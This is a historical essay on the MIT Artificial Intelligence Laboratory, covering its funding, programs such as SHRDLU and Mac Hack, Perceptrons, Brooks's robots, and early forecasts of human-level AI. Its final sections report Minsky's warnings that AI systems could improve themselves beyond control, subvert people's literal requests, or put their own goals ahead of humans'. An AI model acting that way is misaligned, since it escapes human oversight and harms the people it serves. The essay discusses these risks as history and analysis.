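# The MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory: early optimism, forecasts and legacy

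## How the laboratory was founded, funded and led

The MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory was a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that tried to make computers reason, see, handle objects and use language from 1959 to 2003. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two assistant professors of mathematics, started it as the AI Project, or AI Group. In 1963 it joined Project MAC, a much larger computing project at MIT. It became a separate laboratory in 1970, and in 2003 MIT merged it with the Laboratory for Computer Science to form the present Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). The name AI Lab covers all of these stages.

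For most of that time the AI Lab's members practised symbolic AI. Their programs represented knowledge as explicit symbols, such as one for a red block and another for the relation of lying on top of something, and reasoned by applying rules to those symbols. They worked mainly in Lisp, a programming language for handling lists of symbols that McCarthy introduced in 1958. The lab's main funder was the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which the US Defense Department created that same year in response to the Soviet Sputnik satellite. ARPA later became DARPA, the D standing for "Defense".

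### The start, and McCarthy's departure

McCarthy and Minsky already knew each other well. Both had taken part in the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, for which McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence", and both were at MIT by 1957. Accounts differ on how they got their first money. For *A Marriage of Convenience*, four MIT students, Chiou, Music and colleagues (2001), interviewed many of the people involved, including Joel Moses, who had joined the group as one of Minsky's graduate students. Moses was recalling a conversation between other people more than forty years after it took place. He said the two men were walking the halls of Building 26 when they met the director of the Research Laboratory of Electronics and asked him to fund a group on artificial intelligence. The director agreed and asked how much they needed, and he also agreed to their figure of $50,000,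 "which was a lot of money in those days".

McCarthy remembered a different bargain. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), he recalled that the director, Jerome Wiesner, gave them "a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch" in return for help supervising six mathematics graduate students whom Wiesner's laboratory had promised to support. His account mentions no sum of money. The start date also varies between sources: *Funding a Revolution* gives September 1957 in one place and 1958 in another, Moses thought it was about 1958, and both Chiou and colleagues and MIT CSAIL's *CSAIL 20/60 Timeline* give 1959. An informal understanding may well have come a year or two before a recognizable project. Both recollections describe an informal arrangement, and neither mentions a written proposal or a review.

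The new group was short of computer time. IBM had given MIT a 704 computer in 1957 on condition that MIT use it for only one eight-hour shift a day, leaving the other two to IBM and other East Coast institutions. MIT rationed its shift by batch processing. Operators collected everyone's punched cards, ran the programs one after another, and handed back the results later. Programmers found out about small mistakes the next day. Jerome Saltzer, then a graduate student working on MIT's computer systems, told Chiou and colleagues that this was "death on AI programming", which needed a dozen exchanges with the machine in an hour.

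McCarthy proposed timesharing as the remedy in a memo dated 1 January 1959. A person at a terminal spends most of the time reading and thinking, and the computer can serve other people during those pauses. If it switches among their programs fast enough, they can all work interactively on one expensive machine. Others at MIT had built working versions by the end of 1961, and a committee under McCarthy recommended that MIT acquire a large timesharing computer for the whole institute.

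MIT delayed buying the computer because the estimated cost was high and IBM was promising to meet the need at little or no charge if MIT waited for its next line of machines, the 360. The 360 then fell behind schedule. MIT's president, Julius Stratton, suggested another study of demand, but McCarthy had no interest in conducting one. Stanford's president had offered him the chance to build up computer science there, and he accepted in 1962 and went on to found a second AI laboratory. MIT therefore lost one of the group's two founders over a computer purchase rather than a disagreement about artificial intelligence.

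### ARPA's money

A year later MIT had funding for what McCarthy had requested. J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist and former MIT professor, was running ARPA's new computing office and believed strongly in timesharing. He encouraged Robert Fano, an MIT engineer, to propose a large computing effort, which ARPA funded in 1963 with an initial $2.2 million. Fano called it a project rather than a laboratory so that professors could join without leaving their existing laboratories. Its name, Project MAC, stood for both Multiple-Access Computer and Machine-Aided Cognition, and the AI Group was responsible for the second.

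ARPA usually let a project's director divide the grant, but in this case, according to Chiou and colleagues, it guaranteed the AI Group a third. That comes to roughly $730,000 of the first award. They also write that the new money was a hundred times the group's earlier support. Moses remembered that support as $50,000, which would make the increase about fifteenfold, so either his figure is too high or the hundredfold is an exaggeration. Either way, the increase was large for a time when the National Science Foundation was supporting research programs with tens of thousands of dollars.

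The National Research Council puts Project MAC's total budget at $2.3 million a year and describes the third that went to AI as having "few specific objectives". Licklider had a military reason for the spending, because he believed AI would be a key to advanced command-and-control systems, but he defined AI broadly enough to include theorem proving, language, graphics and robot hands. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a 2023 column in Communications of the ACM, adds that ARPA chose well-connected groups without formal competition and did not ask them for particular results. The circle was small enough that Licklider went from ARPA back to MIT, where he ran Project MAC, and then returned to ARPA for a second term. Haigh finds this "a little too cozy by modern standards", though he also credits the same habits with timesharing, computer graphics and the internet.

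These terms suited Minsky, who could pursue whatever looked interesting and hire whoever was good at it, with or without a degree. They also left the AI Group dependent on one patron, whose goodwill rested more on personal trust than on anything written down.

### The split of 1970

By the late 1960s the AI Group had little in common with the rest of Project MAC beyond a shared building. According to one account, they split because Minsky wanted more floor space, Licklider could not find it, and Minsky realised that a separate laboratory would be entitled to its own. The complaint about space was real. In a 1970 memo to Licklider's assistant, Minsky warned that his group faced "self-inundation and collapse of our computer facility" while another group in the project had secured large areas well before it needed them.

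Chiou and colleagues concluded that the AI group's split from Project MAC had no single trigger. Money caused at least as much friction as space. Most of Project MAC's effort had gone into Multics, a timesharing system meant to serve hundreds of people at once, and Saltzer remembered it "soaking up all of the money" while the AI researchers struggled to get their share. Minsky told Licklider in another memo that if they could not reach an agreement, he would ask ARPA to separate his group's funds from the project's. A separate laboratory could also write its own proposals, and ARPA generally gave each laboratory a large sum for its director to divide.

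The AI Group and Project MAC also had different aims. Patrick Winston, then one of Minsky's students, described the group's aim as understanding intelligence and the project's as advancing "the art of computation". The group no longer needed the project's machines, because its hackers (the laboratory's word for programmers devoted to exploring and improving computer systems) had written their own timesharing system.

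This fuller explanation is more convincing because Minsky wrote about money as well as space in his memos at the time. Recollections gathered thirty years later, taken alone, might have recast a quarrel over offices as a difference of philosophy. The separation itself drew little attention, and Winston recalled that "we grad students hardly even noticed".

### The Mansfield Amendment and the 1970s

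The laboratory became independent just as the terms of ARPA's funding were changing. On 19 November 1969, with the Vietnam War making military sponsorship of universities unpopular, Congress passed a defense authorization act containing the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted the Defense Department to supporting basic research of "direct and apparent" use to specific military functions. (Haigh dates the restriction to 1973, but the National Research Council cites the statute itself, Public Law 91-121, for the earlier date.) Lawrence Roberts, who took over ARPA's computing office that same year, had meanwhile given AI its own budget line, with formal subprograms. This made it easier for members of Congress to question AI spending, and some asked why the military was paying for research on chess and checkers.

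The speech-understanding program that Roberts began in 1971 was an example of mission-directed research. It had a fixed term of five years and a budget of $3 million a year. An advisory board had specified in advance that a system should understand 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people on a restricted subject. The 1963 funding terms had set no such target. Several groups competed, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. One system, from Carnegie Mellon University, came close to the target and may have beaten it, but nobody had settled beforehand exactly how to test the results. Some DARPA managers judged the program a failure, and the agency dropped the planned second phase.

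In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill delivered a sceptical survey of AI to the British research council that had commissioned it. He criticised robotics most harshly. The US Defense Department convened an American panel, which raised some of the same questions, and DARPA moved money from robotics to what the historian James Fleck called "mission-oriented direct research". The National Research Council names SRI, a California research institute that had committed itself heavily to robots, as one of the places that suffered. American researchers disagree about how much Lighthill's report influenced the change in funding. One of them, Saul Amarel, said the report "didn't affect this country".

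### Whether there was a first AI winter

In the familiar account of these events, the pioneers promised thinking machines, the machines did not arrive, and the government cut their funding. A writer in the history journal Technology's Stories says that when the new decade opened without such machines, "ARPA sobered up and began to cut AI funding". Later accounts call the years from 1974 to 1980 the first AI winter, a period in which money for AI and confidence in it are said to have fallen sharply. The name dates from the 1980s. Drew McDermott of Yale used it at a conference panel in 1984, by analogy with nuclear winter, to warn about what might be coming.

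This story is partly wrong about the cause. Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment because it was worried about the military's influence over universities, and the amendment applied to all of the Defense Department's basic research. It would have applied to the AI Lab even if all of Minsky's forecasts had come true. Disappointment contributed to the Lighthill episode and the end of the speech program, but the rules had already changed by then.

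The effect on MIT is also doubtful. The National Research Council states that DARPA's AI money for MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon "did not cease or even diminish much", though the demand for interim reports and tangible results grew. Nils Nilsson spent the 1970s at SRI, where the cuts did have an effect. Nevertheless, in the chapter *Boomtimes*, Nilsson (2009) calls roughly 1975 to 1985 a boom and says that the promise of applications sustained overall funding from government and industry despite both Mansfield and Lighthill. In another chapter, *Conferences, Books, and Funding*, he says only that support for basic research in the preceding period "grew and then waned a bit".

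Haigh cites membership figures for SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, the year of Lighthill's report, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978, well into the supposed AI winter, it had 3,500. The association as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so AI was growing faster than the rest of computing. Printed use of the phrase "artificial intelligence" also rose steadily through the 1970s, after stalling for a few years in the mid-1960s, which people usually remember as the golden age.

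Membership measures interest, though, and could grow without any spending by DARPA. Haigh grants that any slowdown in DARPA's spending hit hardest at the few famous laboratories, whose members later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. In an interview with the podcast network TWiT, what happened to them is called a "frost". That seems about right for the AI Lab, though the evidence on its own budget is thin. The National Research Council gives no figures to support its assurance about MIT, and its year-by-year tables of federal AI spending begin only in 1984.

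By then funding was growing quickly. DARPA had announced its Strategic Computing Program in 1983, with $1 billion planned over ten years and a robot land vehicle among its goals. Total federal funding for AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, and the share for applied research rose from 58 to 69 percent. Haigh's next column, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, places the real AI winter after this boom. DARPA abandoned the land vehicle at the end of 1987, companies found that the AI programs they had bought needed costly specialists to maintain them, and interest stayed low for about two decades. Failed promises explain that collapse much better than they explain what happened in the 1970s.

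### The directors

Minsky ran the group through most of the 1960s with Seymour Papert, a mathematician who arrived soon after McCarthy left. They managed as little as possible, which worked as long as ARPA asked few questions. Minsky later wrote to Chiou and colleagues that co-directing meant "never having to discuss non-technical matters", and an engineer named Russell Noftsker handled the daily administration. Minsky did work to keep officials away from his staff. When Project MAC's financial manager noticed beer cans in the trash, against MIT's rules, Minsky claimed they were microwave antennas.

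Minsky was formally director of the independent laboratory only from 1970 to 1972, according to MIT CSAIL's *Marvin Minsky*. Winston thought that neither Minsky nor Papert had "the talent nor the interest in management", and both were glad to pass the job on. Winston took over only two years after his doctorate, as MIT Technology Review's *Patrick Winston* notes. He remained director until 1997, as *Professor Patrick Winston, former director of MIT’s Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, dies* (Conner-Simons and Gordon, 2019) confirms. The laboratory therefore had one director through the new DARPA rules, the boom of the 1980s and the collapse that followed.

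Winston's influence outside MIT came largely through teaching. His 1977 textbook was the most widely adopted early AI textbook, and through it students at universities with no DARPA contract or link to Minsky learned AI as MIT practised it. Haigh, who was assigned an updated edition as a student fifteen years later, points out that the book never mentions neural networks. Winston kept his views when the field changed, and near the end of his life he joked that he belonged to "the lunatic fringe that still works on symbolic reasoning".

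His successor, Rodney Brooks, who became director in 1997, had already broken with that approach. Brooks had made his name with behavior-based robots, which react simply to their sensors and have no central model of the world. What remained of Project MAC after 1970 had become the Laboratory for Computer Science. On 1 July 2003, forty years to the day after Project MAC began, MIT reunited it with the AI Laboratory to form CSAIL. With more than 600 people, CSAIL was the largest laboratory on campus, and Brooks became its first director.

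## What its programs and robots could do, and what they could not

Researchers at the AI Lab typically chose a task that people need intelligence to do, wrote a program for a narrow version of it, and hoped to generalize. Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) set the agenda by arguing that blind trial and error would never get through the roughly 10^120 move choices in chess, so machines had to use knowledge to shorten the search. Two years later, Slagle's *A Heuristic Program that Solves Symbolic Integration Problems in Freshman Calculus* reported an early success. His program, SAINT, solved 52 of 54 problems from MIT's freshman calculus examinations in about two minutes each.

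The group's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* described writing programs for hard technical problems as "almost routine", provided that the necessary knowledge fit into a restricted form. It described vision, language and learning, which any child could manage, as much less clear. These abilities were a harder test of the method than calculus problems, which are exact and self-contained.

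### The Summer Vision Project

According to a popular story, Minsky told one undergraduate, Gerald Sussman, to solve computer vision as a summer job in 1966. *The summer vision project* (Jayatilaka, 2023) gives a variant in which Papert planned to solve most of the field's open problems by the end of that summer.

In *The Summer Vision Project*, a memo dated 7 July, Papert (1966) proposed that the group's summer workers build "a significant part of a visual system". He divided the work among eleven named people. Sussman coordinated the meetings and took on several parts, while others were responsible for color, texture, curves and the record of what the programs had found.

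Papert wanted the system to divide a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", then describe the shape and surface of each region, and finally name the objects by matching them against a stored vocabulary. A cylinder, for example, would appear as a smooth convex face next to a second face with two parallel straight edges and two parallel curved ones. For July he asked only for balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, with uniform faces and a plain background. In August the team was to move on to objects with complicated surfaces, such as a cigarette pack with writing on it, and then to tools and cups.

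Some programs did come out of it. Leslie Lamport, who later became famous for his work on distributed computing, was responsible for tracking which parts of the picture the system had examined. He documented his code that October in the 25-page *Summer Vision Programs* (Lamport, 1966), which he later called "of no technical interest" and could not remember writing. Vision still took up much of the group's effort at the time of *1968–1969 Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1969), which describes the work in detail, and in 1971 toy blocks were still one of the laboratory's two main experimental subjects. Papert's July list therefore kept the laboratory busy for at least five years. He had badly underestimated how much harder cups would be than bricks, though he had not handed the whole of vision to a student.

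### SHRDLU and the world of blocks

According to Brooks, in *The Origins of “Artificial Intelligence”*, Lawrence Roberts (who later ran ARPA's computing office) showed in his 1963 MIT thesis that a computer could recover all the edges of wooden blocks in a carefully lit scene. Other researchers concluded that perception was solvable in principle, at least for blocks, so they could give a program a description of the scene and work on reasoning or language instead.

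Minsky and Papert (1971), in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, called a simplified domain a "micro-world". They wrote that almost any statement about a micro-world would be false of the real world, but that it could be useful for the same reason a physicist's frictionless surface is. They planned to build several micro-worlds and eventually "knit them together".

Terry Winograd, a graduate student under Papert, built the most impressive program, SHRDLU. A person typed English sentences to a simulated one-armed robot, which moved blocks and pyramids on a screen. SHRDLU had a vocabulary of about 200 words and took 5 to 20 seconds on each sentence. The sample dialogue in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) opens with the command "pick up a big red block", when a green block is standing on the red one.

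The grammar consists of programs, one for each main kind of phrase. Given "Pick up a big red block", the clause program finds a verb at the start, which suggests a command. The dictionary marks "pick" as a verb that can take a particle, so the program checks the next word, finds "up", and looks up "pick up", which needs an object. The noun-group program then accepts "a" as a singular determiner, "big" and "red" as adjectives, and "block" as a noun that agrees with "a", and reaches the end of the sentence with nothing missing.

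Meanwhile, other programs work out the meaning by turning the noun group into a description that the system can check against its stored facts. The object must be a block, be red and count as big. Because the person typed "a" and not "the", any object that fits will do. If the search returns a block with the internal name B1, the command becomes a goal to pick up B1.

To pick up B1, the arm has to grasp it and rise. The grasping rule requires a clear top, but B1 is stored as supporting the green block, so the system sets a subgoal of removing the green block. The easiest way is to put it on the table, which requires finding a large enough space there and grasping the green block. The grasping rule therefore calls itself, this time for a block with nothing on top. If a choice causes trouble later in the plan, the system backs up and tries something else, such as a different place for the green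 block.

Winograd's program, SHRDLU, completes its plan before anything moves. The plan contains only three kinds of instruction: move the hand to certain coordinates, grasp, and let go. The arm puts a green block aside and lifts a red one, and the program types "OK". It also records when and why it pursued each of its larger goals. Later in the dialogue, Winograd asks "why did you do that?" several times in a row, and the program goes back through these reasons until it reaches "because you asked me to".

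All of this worked because the program had every relevant fact. It used no camera and was given the exact size, shape, color and position of each object at the start. Objects could not rotate, and each one rested on whatever was directly below its center, so the rules could not represent even a simple bridge. Since the facts about position were complete, the program could treat anything missing from them as false. When Winograd typed that there had been five blocks to the left of the box, the program could correct the number to four.

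Because the program had complete facts about its scene, it could also resolve ambiguous grammar. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" might refer to a pyramid that is already on a block, or to a block that is already in the box. The program checked the scene, found no blue pyramid on a block, and rejected the first reading.

In ordinary conversation, a program has no such scene to check. Winograd's preface gives the example of city councilmen who refuse some women a permit for a demonstration because "they feared violence", or because "they advocated revolution". To work out who "they" are, a reader has to know something about councils, protests and politics, and nobody can list all the facts that might matter. SHRDLU could learn the word "steeple" from one sentence, but only because Winograd defined a steeple as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid.

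Minsky and Papert wrote that the common sense needed to change a tire or get to the airport would fill a small book, and that each new subject would need another. They admitted that each of their "toy" programs could do only one kind of thing, and that changing one usually meant major redesign. They defended this approach by arguing that researchers in a new science learn most by understanding a few problems very deeply. That was a reasonable way to find ideas, and SHRDLU contained many, but the plan to join the microworlds together produced little. In *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, Winograd (1974) concluded that systems like his had handled more of language by keeping to "a very narrow domain".

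### Perceptrons

Winograd had to write SHRDLU's rules by hand. Neural networks could learn from examples instead, but Minsky and Papert had a low opinion of the networks then available. The best known was the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had introduced at Cornell in the late 1950s. In its simplest form, it adds up weighted evidence and outputs yes if the total passes a threshold. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert worked out what such a device could compute, however it was trained.

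A single threshold unit cannot even compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Let x and y be 1 when on and 0 when off, with weights a and b and a threshold t. The unit answers yes when ax + by > t. It would have to satisfy four inequalities:

- Neither input on, answer no: 0 ≤ t
- Only x on, answer yes: a > t
- Only y on, answer yes: b > t
- Both on, answer no: a + b ≤ t

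Adding the second and third inequalities gives a + b > 2t. By the first, t is not negative, so 2t is at least as large as t, and a + b > t. That contradicts the fourth. No weights satisfy all four inequalities, so no training procedure can find weights that do.

The more general result in *Perceptrons* concerns parity, or whether the number of points that are on in a picture is odd. Minsky and Papert let the threshold unit take its input from a first stage of detectors, each of which could compute any function of the points connected to it. They proved that computing parity requires at least one detector to be connected to every point.

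The proof uses the fact that parity depends on how many points are on, not where they are. Averaging a working perceptron over all rearrangements of the points therefore keeps its answers correct, and makes its weighted total depend only on the number of points that are on. If no detector takes input from more than k points, that total is a polynomial of degree at most k. But with n points, the right answer switches between no and yes n times as the count rises from 0 to n, which requires a polynomial of degree at least n. So at least one detector must take input from all n points. Perceptrons were attractive because they combined many small, local observations, but such observations are not enough to compute parity.

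Adding a layer of threshold units solves the exclusive-or problem. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and a third turns on if the first is active and the second is not. But in 1969 nobody had a good general method for training such layers. Minsky and Papert left the mathematical question open, but offered "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile".

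The book did some harm to neural network research, because readers often took its theorems about one trainable layer to apply to networks in general. Many people have blamed it for the field's decline in the 1970s, but some researchers had already left, including a group at SRI that had turned to symbolic robotics. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed participants for a 1996 study, argued that competition from symbolic AI also mattered, and that the story of the book ending the research by itself was partly constructed later. Some work also continued. Brooks, in *Interesting Stuff for Download*, lists a 1979 conference paper in which Kunihiko Fukushima introduced convolutional networks, a multilayer design for recognizing images.

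The slow recovery is further evidence that the book was not the only obstacle. Backpropagation, a practical way to train several layers, spread in the 1980s, but Brooks notes that most networks of that decade had only two or three layers. He adds that deeper ones needed far more computing power and further changes to the training. Minsky and Papert probably hastened a decline that would have happened anyway. Their intuition about further layers was wrong, since multilayer networks now underlie the leading AI systems.

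### Dreyfus and the chess program

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then teaching at MIT, attacked the laboratory's whole method in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote for the RAND Corporation in 1965. In game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, he found quick success with simple tasks, followed by a slowdown. He denied that the successes were evidence of more to come. He argued that a narrow program is a step towards general intelligence only if the same path leads to both, and he compared AI researchers to someone who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon. He also argued that people see what matters in a situation without checking every feature of it, and he saw no reason to think that a program applying rules to separate facts would ever do the same.

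Papert replied in a 1968 memo subtitled *A Budget of Fallacies*, accusing Dreyfus of misdescribing the programs and treating what they had not yet done as impossible for them. Their underlying disagreement was about the burden of proof. Dreyfus could not prove that rules were unable to capture common sense, and Papert had no program to show that they could.

Dreyfus had written that no program could play even amateur chess, and noted that a ten-year-old had beaten one. In late 1966 Richard Greenblatt, one of the AI Group's hackers, began writing a chess program called Mac Hack. It used about fifty rules of thumb to pick out plausible moves, and searched ahead only from those. In 1967 it became the first program to beat a person in a tournament game, and it also beat Dreyfus that year.

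Dreyfus protested that he had only been describing the chess programs of 1965. That is a fair reading of his remark about amateurs, which Mac Hack made out of date. But he had also argued that good players "zero in" on the promising part of the board before they calculate anything, and that a program without this ability would face too many possibilities to search. Mac Hack was early evidence that he was wrong about programs, and later programs proved it by defeating world champions with enormous searches.

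The game had no bearing on his main objection. Chess is as much a microworld as SHRDLU's table, because its rules are fixed and a program can store the whole position. Mac Hack could do nothing but play chess. The objection has held up well as a criticism of the symbolic programs of the 1960s, but not as a limit on computers in general, because networks trained on huge quantities of text can now converse about almost anything.

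### Robots without a model

Rodney Brooks, who joined the MIT faculty in 1984, also thought the symbolic approach had started in the wrong place, but he responded by building robots. SHRDLU had needed a complete description of its world, whereas Brooks's behavior-based robots relied on their sensors, on the principle that "the world is its own best model". In a 1986 paper he described the subsumption architecture. Earlier robots passed information along a chain, from seeing to modelling to planning to acting, and could do nothing until the whole chain worked. Brooks built his control system in layers, each of which connected sensors to motors, and got each layer working before he added another.

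The lowest layer, avoid, uses a ring of sonar sensors. It treats every nearby obstacle as a force pushing the robot away, adds up the forces, and turns the robot in the resulting direction. It also stops the robot if something is directly ahead. With only this layer, the robot stands still in an open space until somebody walks up to it, and then moves away.

The second layer, wander, picks a new random heading about every ten seconds. It combines this heading with the forces from the obstacles and sends the result to the motors, where it briefly replaces the avoid layer's turning command. Brooks called this replacement suppression. The robot now roams without hitting things, and the lower layer's emergency stop still works.

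The third layer, explore, looks for open space in the distance and chooses a heading towards it. That heading suppresses the random one from the wander layer but passes through the same steering process, so the robot goes round obstacles. When the explore layer stops sending headings, the suppression lapses and the robot goes back to wandering. Brooks could add a higher layer without rewriting the lower ones, and if the top layer failed, the robot kept its simpler abilities.

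This approach worked very well for moving about. Genghis, a six-legged robot that Brooks and his colleagues built at the end of the 1980s, weighed about a kilogram and ran on 57 small, simple control programs. It scrambled over rough ground and followed people by their body heat, without a map of either. In 1990 Brooks founded the company iRobot with two MIT graduates, Colin Angle and Helen Greiner. Film in Brooks's archives shows the company's prototype lunar rover making a test landing in 1993. iRobot's best-known product, the Roomba vacuum cleaner of 2002, originally cleaned floors with simple reactions to bumps and walls and no map of the room.

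In 1993 Brooks began a much more ambitious robot, Cog, a humanoid with a head, a torso and eventually two arms. He believed that humanlike intelligence needed a humanlike body and had to develop through contact with people. Cog learned to turn its eyes towards movement, reach for things it saw, and turn a crank. But these skills remained separate, and Cog did not develop in anything like the way a child does. Subsumption used a simple order of priority, which was enough for avoiding walls and wandering down corridors. It offered no general way to choose a sensible action from the many open to a robot that could see, reach and interact with people.

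From 1999 to 2004 Brooks led a DARPA program in which humanoid robots were to learn new tasks by imitating people. Its research questions still included how a robot could tell which parts of a person's action to copy and how it could chain small actions into larger tasks. The wider effort to explain animal behavior through such work also fell short of its early goals. In 2018 Brooks wrote that researchers had a complete wiring diagram of a worm's 302 neurons but still could not simulate much of its behavior.

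## What its researchers predicted and what they feared

Minsky made his first well-known forecast in 1961, when he was 33. "Within our lifetime," he said, "machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He believed that Herbert Simon, who led similar work at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, agreed. He was more definite in a 1967 textbook on the theory of computation, where he wrote that he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes both passages in full.

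Minsky expected success within a generation, which meant by the 1990s if a generation is 25 or 30 years. Computers of that decade could beat the world chess champion but could not follow a children's story. Neither forecast had come true when Minsky died in 2016.

He was confident partly because he thought the hardware was already nearly good enough. On this view most of the remaining work was programming, which had been going well. In a 1961 panel discussion he said it was possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with more memory could match a person "in fairly broad areas". (A 2015 smartphone is almost three million times faster than a 704.) He also bet that a properly programmed 704 could read print faster than a person. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

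### The quotation in Life

Minsky may not have made the forecast he is most famous for. In November 1970 Life magazine published *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article by the journalist Brad Darrach about Shakey, a wheeled robot at SRI. It quoted Minsky as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in "three to eight years". The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, then start to educate itself and become a genius within months. Darrach wrote that other researchers found this timetable a little wishful, and that many of them asked for 15 years instead.

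Minsky denied having said it. The AI historians Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier describe a written protest, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, a leader of the Shakey project who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, told McCorduck that many quotations in the article were "imaginary or completely out of context". He also said that Darrach described the robot hurrying from office to office but never saw it do so, because the team was changing computers during his visit and gave no demonstrations.

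The article also has plain errors. Darrach misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that Shakey, with the right equipment, could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but according to Crevier it could barely navigate a straight corridor.

None of this proves that Darrach invented Minsky's words. Raphael knew what had happened at SRI but not what Minsky had said at MIT, and in 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy of Minsky's rebuttal. Minsky's own memories don't settle the question either. He said in the 1997 interview that he had shared McCarthy's "realism", which put an intelligent system four to four hundred years away, but Muehlhauser found no record of him endorsing that range before 1981. In Web of Stories' *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, recorded in 2011, Minsky recalled telling Kubrick that computers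 in 2001 would speak clearly but not understand much of what they said. This is hard to reconcile with what he published in 1967.

But a forecast of three to eight years is also hard to reconcile with what he and Papert wrote in 1971 about how much common sense was still missing from programs. The quotation therefore doesn't belong on a list of Minsky's forecasts. The 1967 passage is certainly his, and it is enough to show that he expected human-level AI much too soon.

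### What other researchers expected

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. By Muehlhauser's figures, 27 percent expected this within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent later. A majority therefore expected human-level AI by 2022, which was too early, though the most common answer was more than 50 years.

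*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces the individual points on Michie's graph, which show that almost nobody chose ten years or less. A forecast of three to eight years would have made Minsky an outlier even among his colleagues. Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered thought it negligible. Most of the others called it "substantial", and a few "overwhelming". Fear of losing control was thus common among specialists long before it became a public issue.

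McCarthy, by then at Stanford, told a reporter in 1977 that AI still needed conceptual breakthroughs. He said it would take "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first, and "five to 500 years". He had probably been more hopeful earlier, although these remarks are sometimes taken as proof that the founders were cautious all along. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy started his Stanford project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

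Muehlhauser concluded that the hype between 1956 and about 1973 was real but came from a few prominent people. Most early papers in the field gave no timetable. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and by then an MIT professor, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. Muehlhauser admits that his search was not systematic, and suggests that doubters may have had less reason than enthusiasts to publish their views.

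Even a few researchers making bold forecasts could do a lot of damage when one of them ran the AI Lab. Winston, his successor, gave a less personal explanation in 1982. When money for AI was hard to get, he told Fortune, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Students also noticed that results fell short of the promises. Danny Hillis, who first visited the laboratory as a freshman in 1974, wondered whether general intelligence might be close. By the time he returned as a graduate student a few years later, he said, "the problems were looking more difficult".

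Minsky had also become more cautious. In *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), he wrote that it would be "a long time" before anyone understood common sense well enough to make machines as smart as people, but he gave no date.

Armstrong and Sotala studied 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that experts contradicted one another and did no better than non-experts. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that forecasts still varied widely in early 2026. The median forecast in the latest large survey of researchers was 2047, prediction markets pointed to the 2030s, and some heads of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years.

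### Minsky's warnings

Darrach also quoted Minsky as fearing that a computer that could program computers would lead to one that could design a better computer, and that "the spiral could get out of control". People could not simply unplug a machine that ran the economy or the country's defenses, and if they were lucky, the machines "might decide to keep us as pets". This last remark has become famous, but it comes from the same article, and McCorduck wrote that Minsky denied "quotations", in the plural, in his rebuttal, so he may have been denying this one too. Whether or not Minsky said this, the British mathematician I.J. Good had already described machines designing ever better machines in 1959.

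Minsky's later writing is a more reliable guide to his views. In his 1982 essay, he saw no special obstacle to giving machines enough insight into their own workings to improve themselves, once researchers understood common sense. He added that this "might not be so wise to do" and was glad to leave the choice to future generations.

Minsky went much further in *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"* (Minsky, 1984), his afterword to a science-fiction story about people who live partly inside a computer network. He predicted that programming in the usual sense would disappear. People would express what they wanted through words, gestures or examples, and large intelligent programs would work out how to do it. He thought this would bring "some very serious risks".

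One risk is that the program may misread a wish. Someone who states only a goal, instead of writing out every step, leaves the method to the program and no longer knows what the computer will do. The more methods it can choose from, the more ways it has to follow the literal request while defeating its purpose, and the person may find out too late to stop it. Minsky's examples were Faust, the sorcerer's apprentice, and "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a couple's wishes come true in horrible ways.

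Minsky doubted that better communication would solve the problem, because he thought people deceive themselves about what they want. They say they know what they want and just cannot express it clearly, which assumes a single inner self with "pure and unmixed wishes". In Minsky's theory of the mind, a person is instead a collection of many processes with conflicting aims, so a perfectly obedient program might have no single, settled wish to obey.

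The last risk, which he called "ultimate", was that people would be tempted to build programs that pursue goals and also make themselves more powerful. People would do this partly for the power and partly to avoid the effort of deciding what they want. He suggested that a person offered three wishes by a genie might first ask the genie what to wish for. With machines that powerful, "the slightest accident of careless design" could lead them to put their goals ahead of ours. Those goals might even be benevolent, like those of the robots in Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", which protect people from themselves.

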